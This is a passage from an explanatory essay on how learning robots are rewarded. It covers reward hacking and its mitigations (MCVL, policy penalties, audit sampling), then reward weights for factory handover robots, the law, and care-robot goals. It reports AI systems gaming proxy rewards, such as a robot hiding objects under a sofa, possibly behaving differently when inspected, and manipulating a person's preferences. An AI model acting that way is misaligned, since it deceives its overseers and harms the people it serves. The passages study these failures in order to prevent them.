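In the paper's tests, which included traffic control and insulin dosing but no robots, this method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. Nobody knows r in practice, so the researchers chose it by trying several values. The formula also applies only to situations the trusted policy has encountered. In other situations the true reward could be arbitrarily bad, and the researchers left out attempts that reached them when calculating the worst case. They reported separately how often the policies reached such situations. Policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty still did, because the network that estimated the difference between the policies had received too little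 training.

A penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking may also stop improvement. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any penalty strength would rank the intended policy above both the trusted policy and one that exploited the reward. They tried four versions of the penalty in four small grid games, with ten training runs. In one game, no strength worked in any run. In another, a suitable strength existed in at most three of the ten runs, and only one game had a version that worked in all ten. The trusted policies were far from the best possible, and a more skilled one would leave less room for improvement.

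Singha proposes reducing the reward wherever several value estimates, or several human judges, disagree. Singha claims this led to up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, but the test used three simulated annotators as judges. Disagreement is also an unreliable warning sign, since judges can all make the same mistake, as with the simulated hand.

### Refusing to learn from a suspicious reward

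Opryshko and colleagues offer an alternative called MCVL, which filters the experiences that a robot learns from. The program keeps its own estimate of how good different behaviour is, which it first trains on examples without reward hacking. When a new experience brings a reward that differs clearly from the prediction, the program trains two copies of the learner, one with the experience and one without, and scores both resulting policies with its current estimate. If the copy trained with the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

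Suppose a cloth slips over the tidying robot's camera and the reward jumps. A copy of the program that learns from this experience starts throwing cloths. Throwing cloths has little value according to the estimate the program formed while the robot was putting things away, so the experience never enters the training data.

The researchers tested MCVL in four grid games and on three simulated robots, after adding faulty rewards. A robot arm, for example, earned a one-time bonus of 50 for keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames. Over ten runs per task, MCVL performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the faults. Training the simulated robots with MCVL took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

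The clean examples may explain much of MCVL's success. When the researchers removed the filter and kept using the reward model learned from those examples, performance matched that of the learner trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. Without clean examples, MCVL did no better than ordinary training. In the tomato-watering game, it worked only because the researchers supplied a model of which tomatoes were really wet.

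MCVL also can't correct a fault already in its estimate. If the tidying robot's early training taught the program that every vanished item is worth 2, the program will score an item under the sofa as highly as one in the cupboard. If the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, accepting an experience provably lowers the true return by at most 2ε compared with ignoring it. This guarantee covers one experience at a time, so many small losses could still add up.

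### Measuring what the reward leaves out

Whichever remedies engineers choose, they need a way to notice behaviour that nobody predicted. The simplest is to record a measure of the intended goal that isn't part of the reward. For the tidying robot, someone can open the cupboard and count the objects inside. If the robot learns to use the sofa instead of the cupboard, the count will fall to zero even though the return rises. Osei tracked deliveries to the bin in this way, and Opryshko and colleagues recorded a measure of true performance that they never gave to their learners.

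A single success rate can miss a great deal, as the wrong-drawer experiments showed. The log should also include side effects, such as broken items, objects moved unnecessarily and contact with people, as well as how often someone had to intervene. For a robot with a video reward model, developers can use these records to continue the check they made before training.

People don't have to inspect every session, but a few inspections are not enough to catch rare faults reliably. If the robot hides things in 5% of sessions, inspecting 20 sessions at random has a 64% chance of catching at least one case. It takes 59 inspections to raise that chance to 95%. Inspectors should come after the robot has finished, because it may behave differently with a person in the room.

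The measure also stops being an independent check if engineers use it to select policies. Suppose they train ten versions of the robot and keep the one with the highest cupboard count. They could end up keeping a version that throws everything into the cupboard, including plates. The engineers then need another measure that they have not used for selection, such as the number of unbroken plates. They also need to agree, before the robot starts work, on a rule for when to switch it off.

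## Who decides what a workplace robot is rewarded for?

A robot that hands parts to a worker can raise output by moving faster, but the worker then has to reach and grip faster too. Suppose that fast handovers give 60 parts an hour and put a strain of 6 on the worker, on some agreed scale, while slow ones give 50 parts and a strain of 2. The developer combines the two numbers:

reward = parts − w × strain

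The weight w sets how many parts an hour one unit of strain is worth.

| w | Fast handovers | Slow handovers | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 | Fast |
| 2 | 48 | 46 | Fast |
| 2.5 | 45 | 45 | Either |
| 3 | 42 | 44 | Slow |

Fast handovers bring ten more parts and four more units of strain, so the robot goes fast whenever w, the weight on strain, is below 10/4 = 2.5. Engineers can count the parts and, with more difficulty, measure the strain, but they can't determine by measurement whether w should be 2 or 3, because that depends on how much discomfort a worker should bear for ten more parts. A developer who leaves strain out of the reward also makes this choice, by setting w to 0.

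Strain also differs between workers. For a worker with a sore shoulder, it might be 9 at the fast speed and 3 at the slow one. With w = 2, slow handovers then score 44 and fast ones 42, so the robot should slow down for her, but it will go fast if the developers trained it on an average worker's strain.

Other numbers, such as the production target, matter as much as the weight. If the employer expects 440 parts in an eight-hour shift, slow handovers throughout would leave the worker 40 short. To meet the target, the worker would need the robot to go fast for at least half the shift, or would have to make up the time elsewhere, perhaps during breaks.

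### From the developer to the worker

The developer who trains the policy is the first to decide what the robot is rewarded for. *KinetIQ Ascend*, a report published on 25 June 2026 by Humanoid, which builds humanoid robots for factories and warehouses, describes one such decision in unusual detail. It covers real two-armed robots that practised production tasks around the clock, though not yet at a customer's site. All the results are the company's own.

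The robot receives a positive reward for completing the task and a penalty for mistakes it can recover from, such as a failed grasp. The reward has no separate term for speed, because discounting already favours it. If the force at the robot's wrist passes a limit, the attempt ends and the robot misses the reward for success. After about five days of practice, a robot that moved bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor moved 412 an hour instead of 291. In another task, the robot took an item out of a cluttered box and handed it to a person. After three days, its success rate with water bottles had risen from 80% to 98%, and its successful picks per hour had risen by 85%.

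The published formula has no term for the person who takes the item. The company presents the force limit as protection for the hardware, though it may also protect people. Because an attempt ends when the person takes the item, discounting could penalise the robot for the person's hesitation. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, success after 13 seconds is worth 0.51, but only 0.44 if the person hesitates for three seconds longer. Training might therefore teach the robot to hold the item where it is easy to take, or to push it closer to people than they like. Humanoid reports throughput, two success rates and duration for this task, and none of these would distinguish between the two behaviours.

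The company uses few reward terms to avoid the tuning, loopholes and measurement problems that come with many. A penalty for strain on the worker would bring all three problems, because the robot would have to track the worker's body.

The people further along the chain decide other things. An integrator is a firm that builds a robot into a complete workstation.

| Who | What they can change | What they usually can't change |
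|---|---|---|
| Developer | Definition of success, penalties, discount factor, force limit | The employer's targets |
| Integrator | Layout, reaching distances, speed caps, the robot's share of the work | The reward behind a finished policy |
| Employer | Which robot to buy, hourly targets, breaks, instructions to supervisors | The reward, unless it pays for retraining |
| Worker | When to take a part, when to press stop, what to report | The reward, the speed cap and the target |

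Changing w after training has no effect until somebody retrains the policy. An integrator or employer can still change how fast the robot moves, but speeding it up works badly. When Humanoid ran one policy a quarter faster, the policy's average reward fell from about 0.8 to about 0.4, and only further training restored it. A speed cap is simpler, but it slows every movement, including those that don't affect anyone.

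The employer may gain more influence if robots go on learning at work. Humanoid plans to treat each intervention by a supervisor as a sign of failure that the policy should learn to avoid. What the robots learn will then depend on when supervisors step in. A supervisor who acts when the line stops, but not when a colleague has to stretch for every part, will teach the robots to avoid stoppages but not to avoid making colleagues stretch. The employer would set part of the reward through its instructions to supervisors, perhaps without realising it.

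### Putting the worker's comfort into the reward

Researchers have built robots whose reward includes the person. Lagomarsino, Lorenzini and colleagues (2023), in *Maximising Coefficiency of Human-Robot Handovers through Reinforcement Learning*, had a robot arm hand a mug to each of 12 people who were making coffee. The program tried different angles for the mug, distances from the person and speeds of approach, and looked for the combination with the highest reward. The reward was the average of three scores, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best:

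- Mental comfort, half of which came from how steadily the person's head pointed towards the mug and half from how soon they began to move.
- Physical comfort, which fell as the person's joints came close to the ends of their range, and which counted only the worst moment of the handover.
- The robot's energy use, where a higher score meant less energy.

The reward gave equal weight to mental comfort, posture and energy, so the robot's electricity use counted as much as the person's posture. Suppose one handover scores 0.7 for mental comfort, 0.9 for posture and 0.4 for energy, while another scores 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The averages are 0.67 and 0.70, so the program chooses the second, which is worse for the person's body. If posture counted double, the first would score higher, at 0.73 to 0.68.

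Lagomarsino and colleagues justify the equal weights by arguing that a robot that optimises only for the person's posture makes long, awkward movements that people find unpleasant, and that high energy use often goes with movements that are too fast or unnatural. They report that the robot met the preferences of most participants and improved perceived comfort and trust. But the study tested 12 people making coffee, so it can't show what happens to workers' shoulders over months of shifts.

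The scores are also proxies. The score for mental comfort would rise if a person watched the robot closely because its movements worried them, or if a worker reached for a part early because they were in a hurry. The posture score covers one handover at a time, so it is the same whether the worker takes 20 parts an hour or 60. That was reasonable for a mug of coffee, but in a factory the number of repetitions may matter more than any single posture.

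Rapid Entire Body Assessment (REBA) is an established method for turning a person's posture into a risk score. *Ergonomic Optimization in Worker-Robot Bimanual Object Handover* (2024) used it in reinforcement learning for two-handed handovers in virtual reality. Other systems change who does which job instead of changing the reward. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review, describes one that gives the robot priority for tasks whose REBA score exceeds a safe threshold. Another estimates fatigue from the energy a worker has spent, passes tasks to the robot when fatigue exceeds a limit, and returns them once the worker has recovered. A third measures electrical signals from the shoulder muscles and lets the robot take on more of the effort as those muscles tire.

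In these systems, whoever sets the threshold makes the same kind of decision as whoever sets w. The threshold can also become a target. A program that hands work back as soon as a worker has recovered could keep everyone just below the fatigue limit all day, removing the pauses in which people used to rest.

Workers can also supply the reward by rating or comparing the robot's movements. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) is about this approach in human–robot collaboration. Nobody writes down w, but the workers' answers imply it. If they would give up as many as 12 parts an hour to avoid the four extra units of strain, they have set w at 3. The answers will depend on which workers are asked and whether they lose money when output falls.

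### Injuries in robotic warehouses

The best-known evidence on robots, work pace and injury comes from Amazon. It covers whole warehouses with and without robots, and none of the sources attributes an injury to a learned reward. But it shows what can happen to people when robots change the speed and content of their jobs.

George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) reports that robotic warehouses had 40% fewer severe injuries than traditional ones but 77% more non-severe injuries. The increase was sharpest in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays. The researchers, Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, used data from more than 140 Amazon warehouses and read thousands of online posts by workers, some of whom described working with robots as "not physically exhausting". Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries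 but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds* attributes the extra minor injuries to higher productivity demands and repetitive tasks at peak times.

Whether the robots made these warehouses safer depends on another weight, which is how much a severe injury counts relative to a non-severe one. Suppose a traditional warehouse has 2 severe and 4 non-severe injuries per 100 workers each year. Applying the two percentages would change these to 1.2 and 7.1, so the total would rise from 6 to 8.3. With these invented starting figures, the change is an improvement only if one severe injury counts for more than about four non-severe ones.

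OnLabor, a blog on labour law, quotes a report by a coalition of unions that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, a rate over 54% higher than at its other sites. Amazon replies that in its own data for 2022, recordable injuries and injuries that led to lost working time were both less frequent at robotic sites. The years and the categories differ, so both claims could be true. The unions and Amazon both have an interest in the answer, so the university researchers' figures are the best of the three, although robotic and traditional warehouses may differ in ways other than their robots.

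Some separate evidence links pace to injury. In a survey of Amazon workers by Gutelius and Pinto, reported by Fortune (2023), those who had trouble keeping up were more likely to get hurt. The survey can't show which came first, since an injury also makes it harder to keep up. In the same survey, 63% agreed that the company had made safety a high priority. Amazon says that its investments in safety, including automating repetitive tasks, are helping to reduce injuries.

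If higher targets caused the extra minor injuries, a better reward function would not have prevented them, because the employer sets those targets and would still set them whatever the robots were rewarded for.

### What the law covers

No European rule discussed here specifies what a developer must reward. Several restrict what a robot may do regardless of its reward, and one comes close to governing the choice between fast and slow handovers.

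The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress to the minimum possible, taking into account principles such as differences in strength and stamina and "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". A robot that presents a part every minute whether or not the worker is ready seems to conflict with this last principle, while one that waits for the worker does not. But the regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, which may not include a person who only takes parts from it. The duty also falls on the manufacturer, who doesn't set the hourly target.

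The regulation has specific rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which includes robots that keep learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that can be foreseen from the intended learning. The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the robot at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during the learning phase. Machine-learning systems that perform safety functions need special approval procedures. These procedures would probably not apply to a policy that learns to hand over parts faster and has a conventional safety layer around it.

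Liability law takes effect only after someone has suffered harm. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning. A manufacturer remains liable for faulty software and updates under its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. An employer that retrained a robot with a much lower w might therefore take on the manufacturer's liability if the change altered the robot's performance and raised the risk in ways the original risk assessment had not foreseen.

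A reward function could also become evidence in court under the directive. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the case is too complex to prove in full, the judge must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, and the company can then try to rebut it. But the directive covers death, injury and medically recognised psychological harm, not fatigue alone. A worker whose shoulder wears out over several years would also have to distinguish the robot's contribution from that of her other lifting.

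The AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. In July 2026, the European Union postponed this duty and most others for such systems. For the uses listed in the Act's third annex, which include employment according to the National Law Review, the duty now applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The listed employment uses include monitoring workers' performance and assigning tasks based on their individual behaviour. A program that assigns jobs based on workers' measured fatigue might therefore well count as high-risk, though a robot arm that only hands over parts probably would not.

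The same amendment moved machinery out of the main part of the Act. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The amendment lists the articles these requirements must reflect, but omits the one with the duty to inform workers. Workers might therefore have a right to be told about software that measures them but not about a robot they work beside. Even where the duty applies, an employer can fulfil it without disclosing the reward or consulting anyone about it.

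German law gives employees more than a right to information. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, before introducing technology designed to monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Courts have applied this rule to technology that is capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer's purpose, so it would probably cover a robot that records how long each worker takes to accept a part. This has the slightly odd result that a works council has a clearer say over a robot that measures workers' strain in order to reduce it than over one that collects no data on workers. Section 87 also gives the council a say in workplace rules on health protection, which may offer another way to negotiate over the pace of work.

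ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robots themselves and another on complete workstations. It deals mainly with safeguards, stopping, speed and contact force, and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. It doesn't specify how much weight a robot's reward should give to strain on workers, so a robot could stay within every limit on contact force and still make someone reach too far 400 times a day.

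### Who should set the weight?

Employers have a strong claim to decide. They know the whole process, are responsible for safety at work, and can combine a fast robot with more breaks or a rotation between stations. They also decide whether to buy a robot, and Humanoid writes that a robot has to keep pace with people doing the same job to be worth using. The main objection is that the employer gets the benefit while the worker bears the burden. If each part brings in €1, the fast handover earns the employer €10 an hour, and the worker gets the four units of strain. The employer pays for some of the resulting harm through sick leave and compensation, but an injury that develops slowly may appear only after the worker has left the job.

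Workers can feel strain directly, including discomfort that a posture score misses. Lagomarsino and colleagues stress that comfort depends on a person's build and their confidence with technology, so a single setting won't suit everybody. But a worker who gets a bonus for output, or fears dismissal for missing a target, may ask for the fast setting and regret it later. A care resident who depends on the people offering the choice is under similar pressure. Elected representatives are harder to pressure, but a majority vote for the fast setting (w = 2) would still leave a colleague with a sore shoulder working at that speed.

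The argument for involving regulators is that firms compete. An employer that sets w at 3 gets 50 parts an hour while a rival with w at 2 gets 60, so even a considerate firm has a reason to lower the weight. A legal minimum would apply to both. However, a regulator can't sensibly prescribe w itself, because if the developer measures strain from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the threshold of 2.5 becomes 0.25 and nothing else changes. A rule would have to limit something that inspectors can check at the workstation, such as the number of reaches per hour. Companies would then have a reason to do well on that measure and neglect the others.

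These objections apply to different parts of the decision, which is a reason to divide it. A regulator could set an upper limit on strain, and workers' representatives could negotiate the weight and the hourly target together, because a change to one can cancel out a change to the other. Individual workers would need to be able to slow the robot down without losing pay. The employer could choose freely within those limits. The effect of the strain limit would depend heavily on how it was defined. A maximum of 4 at any time would rule out fast handovers, whatever the value of w. A maximum average of 4 over the shift would allow four fast hours and four slow ones, exactly enough to produce the 440 parts.

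## Who decides what a care robot is rewarded for?

Most care robots give reminders, chat, play games or help with chores, and few seem to keep learning from reward once they are in someone's home. *Living with a robot at home* lists cleaning, medication reminders, physical help and companionship among the usual jobs of robots for older people. According to *Co-STAR* (2026), a study of a therapy robot, most robots that work by themselves in the homes of people with dementia offer games, reminders and conversation. Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues (2025) write in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* that in most studies of robots helping with everyday tasks, a person operated the robot by remote control.

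Paro, an older robot seal that many care homes use to calm or entertain residents, does learn from a simple kind of reward. Its maker says it repeats whatever it did just before someone stroked it and avoids what it did before someone hit it. The people who handle the seal decide what it learns, and little can go wrong.

Somebody also has to choose the goals of a robot that doesn't learn. Fortune (2026) reports that ElliQ, a companion robot from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations and suggests stretching exercises without waiting for a command. According to The Robot Report, it also manages health goals and can alert clinicians to changes in sleep, mood and activity. Intuition Robotics says that the user, a relative, a clinician or a care team can set the health goals.

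The people and organisations involved with a care robot may want different things. An older person may want company, or to be left alone. Relatives often want reassurance, and staff want less lifting and fewer interruptions. A care provider wants few accidents and low costs, while an insurer or public payer wants fewer hospital stays. The manufacturer needs customers to renew, and the customer may not be the user. For example, Wessling (2022), in *Intuition Robotics partners with NY State Office for the Aging*, reported that the state agency would place ElliQ in more than 800 homes.

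### Fewer falls and fewer walks

Suppose a care home buys a learning robot to keep a resident company, and the developer sets its only reward as −1 each time she falls. The robot can encourage her to walk to the garden twice a day. It can also fetch everything she needs and suggest another television programme whenever she gets up.

| | Encourages walks | Discourages walks |
|---|---|---|
| Walks per year | 728 | 104 |
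| Risk of falling on each walk | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Expected falls per year | 0.73 | 0.21 |

Training favours discouraging her from walking, even though she has grown weaker and each walk has become twice as risky. The reward counts falls but not her strength, the garden or the people she meets there. The provider gets a better safety record, the payer may have fewer fractures to treat, and her family worries less. She benefits too, since a fall can be serious, but she never agreed to give up those other things in return for fewer falls.

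Scoring the robot on falls per walk would favour encouraging people to walk, but the robot could then improve its score by adding short, safe trips along the corridor. If the developer adds a reward for walking, somebody must still decide whether one fall outweighs 1,200 walks, the trade-off in this example.

The robot and its figures are invented, but something similar has happened with human carers. King, Pecanac and colleagues (*Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, 2018) interviewed hospital nursing staff whose managers were pressing them to reach zero falls. Some responded by restricting patients' movement.

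### Medicines and unnecessary prompts

A second hypothetical robot earns +1 for each dose that leaves the pill dispenser. One reminder succeeds 80% of the time, and repeating it every minute succeeds 95% of the time. With two doses a day, nagging earns the robot 57 points on average in a 30-day month, instead of 48. The robot loses no points for irritating the user, and it still earns the point if she throws the pill away to stop the noise.

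The payer and the manufacturer gain a better adherence figure. The resident also gains if she needs the medicine and had just forgotten it. But she may be refusing it because it makes her dizzy, and a dispenser can't distinguish refusing from forgetting.

Yuan and colleagues tried to design a reward to discourage unnecessary help. They trained a program for a humanoid robot entirely in simulation, with a simulated person who has dementia and is shopping from a list. At each step, the person may become forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. The robot can stay silent, encourage the person, give a hint or give an instruction. Completing a step of the task earns 50 points, minus 1 for encouragement, 3 for a hint or 5 for an instruction. The robot loses 5 points if the person becomes angry and 1 point for each of the other problems.

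The researchers wanted the robot to give as little help as would work, so that people would stay independent. But the best policy they found gives a hint even when the person has no difficulty. This follows from the probabilities in their simulator, where a person who is doing well and gets no help has a 30% chance of becoming forgetful, 30% of becoming confused, 5% of becoming angry and 20% of becoming disengaged. If these chances are independent, the probability of avoiding all four problems is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 37%. A hint removes the risks of forgetfulness and confusion, which raises the probability to 76%. Counting only the points for completing the step, the robot averages 0.37 × 50 ≈ 19 if it stays silent and 0.76 × 47 ≈ 36 if it gives a hint.

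The deduction of 3 is therefore far too small to make silence worthwhile. It also applies only when the person completes the step, so the robot loses no more reward for a failed hint than for silence. The simulator assumes that hints and instructions never make anyone angrier, so the robot could not learn that they annoy people. The researchers have not tested the policy on patients, so this isn't a case of reward hacking in a real home, and they plan to have dementia experts and people with Alzheimer's disease assess it. But it shows how a developer who values independence can still write a reward that favours constant prompting.

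### Rewarding attention

Developers can also base the reward on a person's reaction. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a robot that chose jokes and earned reward when people laughed or smiled. Another robot told stories and earned reward when the listener's engagement rose. Rewarding the change in engagement instead of its level works much like potential-based shaping, so the robot gains little by making the conversation longer.

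*Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) describes a trial in which Lindsey, a tour guide robot at a museum in Lincoln, England, was rewarded for visitors' level of engagement. A neural network estimated engagement from the robot's camera about once a second, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program classed the average for each action as low, medium or high and drew the reward at random from that third of the scale. On Lindsey's earlier tours, the order of exhibits was fixed and visitors chose whether to hear more about each one. During eight weeks of learning, the robot chose the order and decided whether to say more.

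Visitors saw 22.8% more exhibits on average than with the fixed tours, and the share of completed tours rose by over 30%. When the researchers brought the fixed tours back for two weeks, both figures returned to about their old level. But the camera detected less engagement during the learning period than before or after it. The researchers suggest that face masks interfered with the engagement model. Masks would explain the difference from the last two weeks only if fewer visitors wore them then.

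The reward is another possible explanation. The robot earned some reward for every action, so ten actions averaging 0.4 earned a total of 4.0, while six averaging 0.6 earned only 3.6. A policy can therefore earn more by keeping mildly interested people for longer, and Del Duchetto and Hanheide note that their reward favours long tours.

A resident who needs help to leave her chair can't walk away from a robot that bores her, as a museum visitor can. The robot might also get more reward for holding her attention than for encouraging her to call a friend. Participants in New York's ElliQ programme averaged 33.6 interactions each per day, according to Fortune (2023). They also reported benefits to their well-being, and the article doesn't say that the company trains the robot on this number. If the company did, the robot would get the same reward for an unwanted interruption as for a pleasant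 chat.

A robot's physical presence may strengthen its influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare research in which people trusted physical robots more than tablets and were more likely to follow the robots' instructions. In another study it cites, people's trust in a robot grew over repeated sessions, but they trusted it no more than its on-screen version. The evidence is mixed, but it gives developers a reason to be cautious about rewarding a robot when people comply.

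### Changing what someone wants

A reward based on a person's reactions can also favour changing that person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want a program to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he rates it −100. But he then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each further one +100. After three, the program has scored 100 points more than if it had shown him none.

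The same could happen with the resident who likes to walk. Suppose a robot earns reward for how content she looks, and she averages 0.6 per day if it encourages her walks, because they tire her. If it keeps her in her chair, she is frustrated for ten days and averages 0.2, then gets used to it and averages 0.8. Without discounting, the returns are:

| Days counted | Encourages walks | Keeps her seated |
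|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 60 | 36 | 42 |

Over periods longer than 30 days, the policy that earns the robot the most reward is to make the woman it cares for stop wanting to walk. She may really be content at the end, but she would have objected to the whole plan when the robot arrived.

Counting fewer days would prevent this outcome, but Carroll and colleagues show that it doesn't prevent all unwanted influence. For example, a program that counts only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead would take into account that users lose trust. Asking the person for a single verdict at the end doesn't help either, because her early frustration would then be ignored.

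Relying on her judgement at the start could tie her to a wish she has outgrown, even though it seems safer. If she filled in the settings soon after a bad fall, when she was afraid to stand, the robot would go on discouraging walks after her confidence returned. Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule under which the robot may act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing by every judgement she could come to hold. When her earlier and later judgements conflict, the rule may allow the robot only to do nothing.

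They compare eight such rules and find that each either permits undesirable influence or can make the system too cautious to be useful. Their examples are small and invented, without data from real users, so they show that the problem is possible but not how often it occurs. They also assume that the program knows exactly how the person's wishes will change, which a real care robot would have to guess.

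### What ethicists think care requires

*In the Hands of Machines?* (Robert and Linda Sparrow, 2006) argues that robots can't meet the social and emotional needs that arise in almost every care task. The Sparrows expect economic pressure to turn any saving in labour into less human contact. They also consider it unethical to replace real social contact with an imitation, so in their view a robot rewarded for smiles has the wrong aim, even if it measures smiles accurately.

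Amanda and Noel Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the Robots*, share some of these worries but accept that robots could make older people less dependent and give them more opportunities for social contact. They discuss six risks, including less human contact, loss of privacy, deception and loss of liberty. A robot allowed to switch off a forgotten cooker might later stop someone from climbing on a chair. Discouraging someone from going for a walk would also restrict their liberty, though mildly.

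In *Designing Robots for Care*, Aimee van Wynsberghe (2013) asks designers to begin with a particular care practice and the values it expresses, such as attentiveness and responsiveness. She compares a robot that lifts a patient by itself with a powered suit worn by a nurse. Both reduce the strain on the nurse's back, but the suit also keeps the nurse in contact with the patient. On this view, accompanying someone to the garden includes noticing that she is sad, which a count of walks or falls would miss.

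Defenders of care robots emphasise what people could do with them. Borenstein and Pearson argue in *Robot Caregivers* (2010) that robots could give more freedom both to people who need care and to those who provide it. Someone who no longer has to wait for an assistant can get up when she likes. Sorell and Draper, in *Robot Carers, Ethics, and Older People* (2014), put autonomy ahead of other aims, including safety, for older people who can make their own decisions. A robot designed on that principle would help a resident take a walk that her daughter thinks is too risky.

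This disagreement is partly about facts. Stanford APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* summarises a study whose findings count against the Sparrows' economic prediction, though measures of quality may not capture how much time staff spend talking with residents. The Sparrows also object to imitation on moral grounds, and better staffing figures don't resolve that objection.

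### Whose aims prevailed in one care home

The anthropologist James Wright watched a Japanese care home introduce three robots: Hug, which lifts people; Paro, a robot seal; and Pepper, a humanoid. *Robots vs migrants?* (Wright, 2019) draws on his seven months of fieldwork there. AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, a published conversation between Wright and another anthropologist, Jason Danely, includes his account of what happened.

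The national government had largely set the aims. According to *Issues in applications of nursing care robots*, Japan's economy ministry chose "priority areas" for such robots, and 70% of care workers report lower back pain, which made a lifting robot seem clearly useful. Care workers in Wright's care home rejected the lifting robot, Hug, perhaps more firmly than the other two robots, even though over 80% of them had back pain. They wanted to care with their own hands, and some thought it disrespectful to move residents by machine. The robots also created new work, because staff had to clean, store, update and move them.

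The workers weren't against technology in general. They used tablets for their records, and the home later adopted robotic vacuum cleaners, which did a job the staff disliked. Wright found very little contact between the engineers who ran the national project and the people who would use the robots.

The government and engineers decided what to develop, and the staff largely decided what to use. The residents appear to have had the least influence. If a resident enjoyed Paro, or would have preferred being lifted by Hug to being lifted by an exhausted worker, that might have counted for less than the trouble the robot caused the staff. The study covers one home and isn't about reward functions, but a developer who asked only the ministry what to reward would have prioritised reducing back strain and missed what the workers valued.

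### Her own settings, or somebody else's

The simplest option is to let the resident decide. Andriella and colleagues distinguish customisation, where the user changes the robot's settings, from personalisation, where the robot adapts itself to an individual. Settings are easier to understand but take time and confidence to use. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) describes a drawing study in which older adults preferred to judge and approve a robot's suggestions rather than hand over the decisions.

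The resident could choose "come with me when I walk, and don't comment on the risk", which works well if the robot can do both. But she can choose only from the options on the menu, and if the developer trained the policy only to reduce falls, a setting called "encouragement" might change little more than the robot's tone of voice. She also has to consent to the robot learning, since a robot that learns in use must sometimes try actions that turn out badly.

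If the person receiving care has dementia, somebody else may have to decide what the robot is rewarded for. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to presume that an adult can make their own decisions, and an unwise choice doesn't prove that they can't. Anyone who decides for the person must act in the person's best interests, take account of their past and present wishes, and consider less restrictive options. Restraint must be necessary to prevent harm to the person and proportionate to the risk.

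Under these rules, a daughter couldn't choose the setting with the fewest falls just because it lets her sleep better. She would have to ask whether her mother valued her walks and whether better shoes or a handrail would help. A robot that blocks the door restricts her mother's movement, but it's less clear how the rules apply to one that persuades her to stay in by always mentioning the rain. Her mother's past and present wishes may also conflict, which leaves the daughter with much the same problem that Carroll and colleagues couldn't solve mathematically.

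### Designing with residents and staff

Wright wants developers to involve users at every stage, from design to disposal. The Sparrows likewise propose deliberating with older people as an ethical test for care robots. In the walking example, residents could tell the developer that the garden matters more to them than the number of steps. Staff could point out that nobody is free to help if someone falls at seven in the morning.

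Some systems let carers influence a robot's behaviour after the design is finished. *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise* (2026) presents a robot for people with dementia that uses content chosen by their carers, and notes that most personalised robots give little role to anyone but the user. *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy* describes a robot that asks a supervisor before trying a new action and learns from the answer. Here, a nurse could veto "suggest television" when a resident is just standing up. But the nurse's answers become part of the reward, and she might approve the same suggestion on a busy evening.

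Residents who help with the design may have moved or died before the robot arrives, and the residents who replace them may want something else. People with severe dementia are the hardest to include in the design and often depend most on the robot.

### Putting it to a vote

Social choice theory studies how to combine different people's preferences into one decision. Suppose the resident, her family and the staff vote on whether the robot should leave her to walk alone, accompany her, or encourage her to stay seated. The staff like accompanied walks least, because the robot blocks the corridor and needs attention.

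| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Alone | Accompanied | Seated |
| Family | Accompanied | Seated | Alone |
| Staff | Seated | Alone | Accompanied |

Walking alone beats accompanied walks, accompanied walks beat staying seated, and staying seated beats walking alone, each by two votes to one. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. For example, if the first vote is between walking alone and accompanied walks, walking alone wins and then loses to staying seated. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for ranking three or more options from people's individual rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case.

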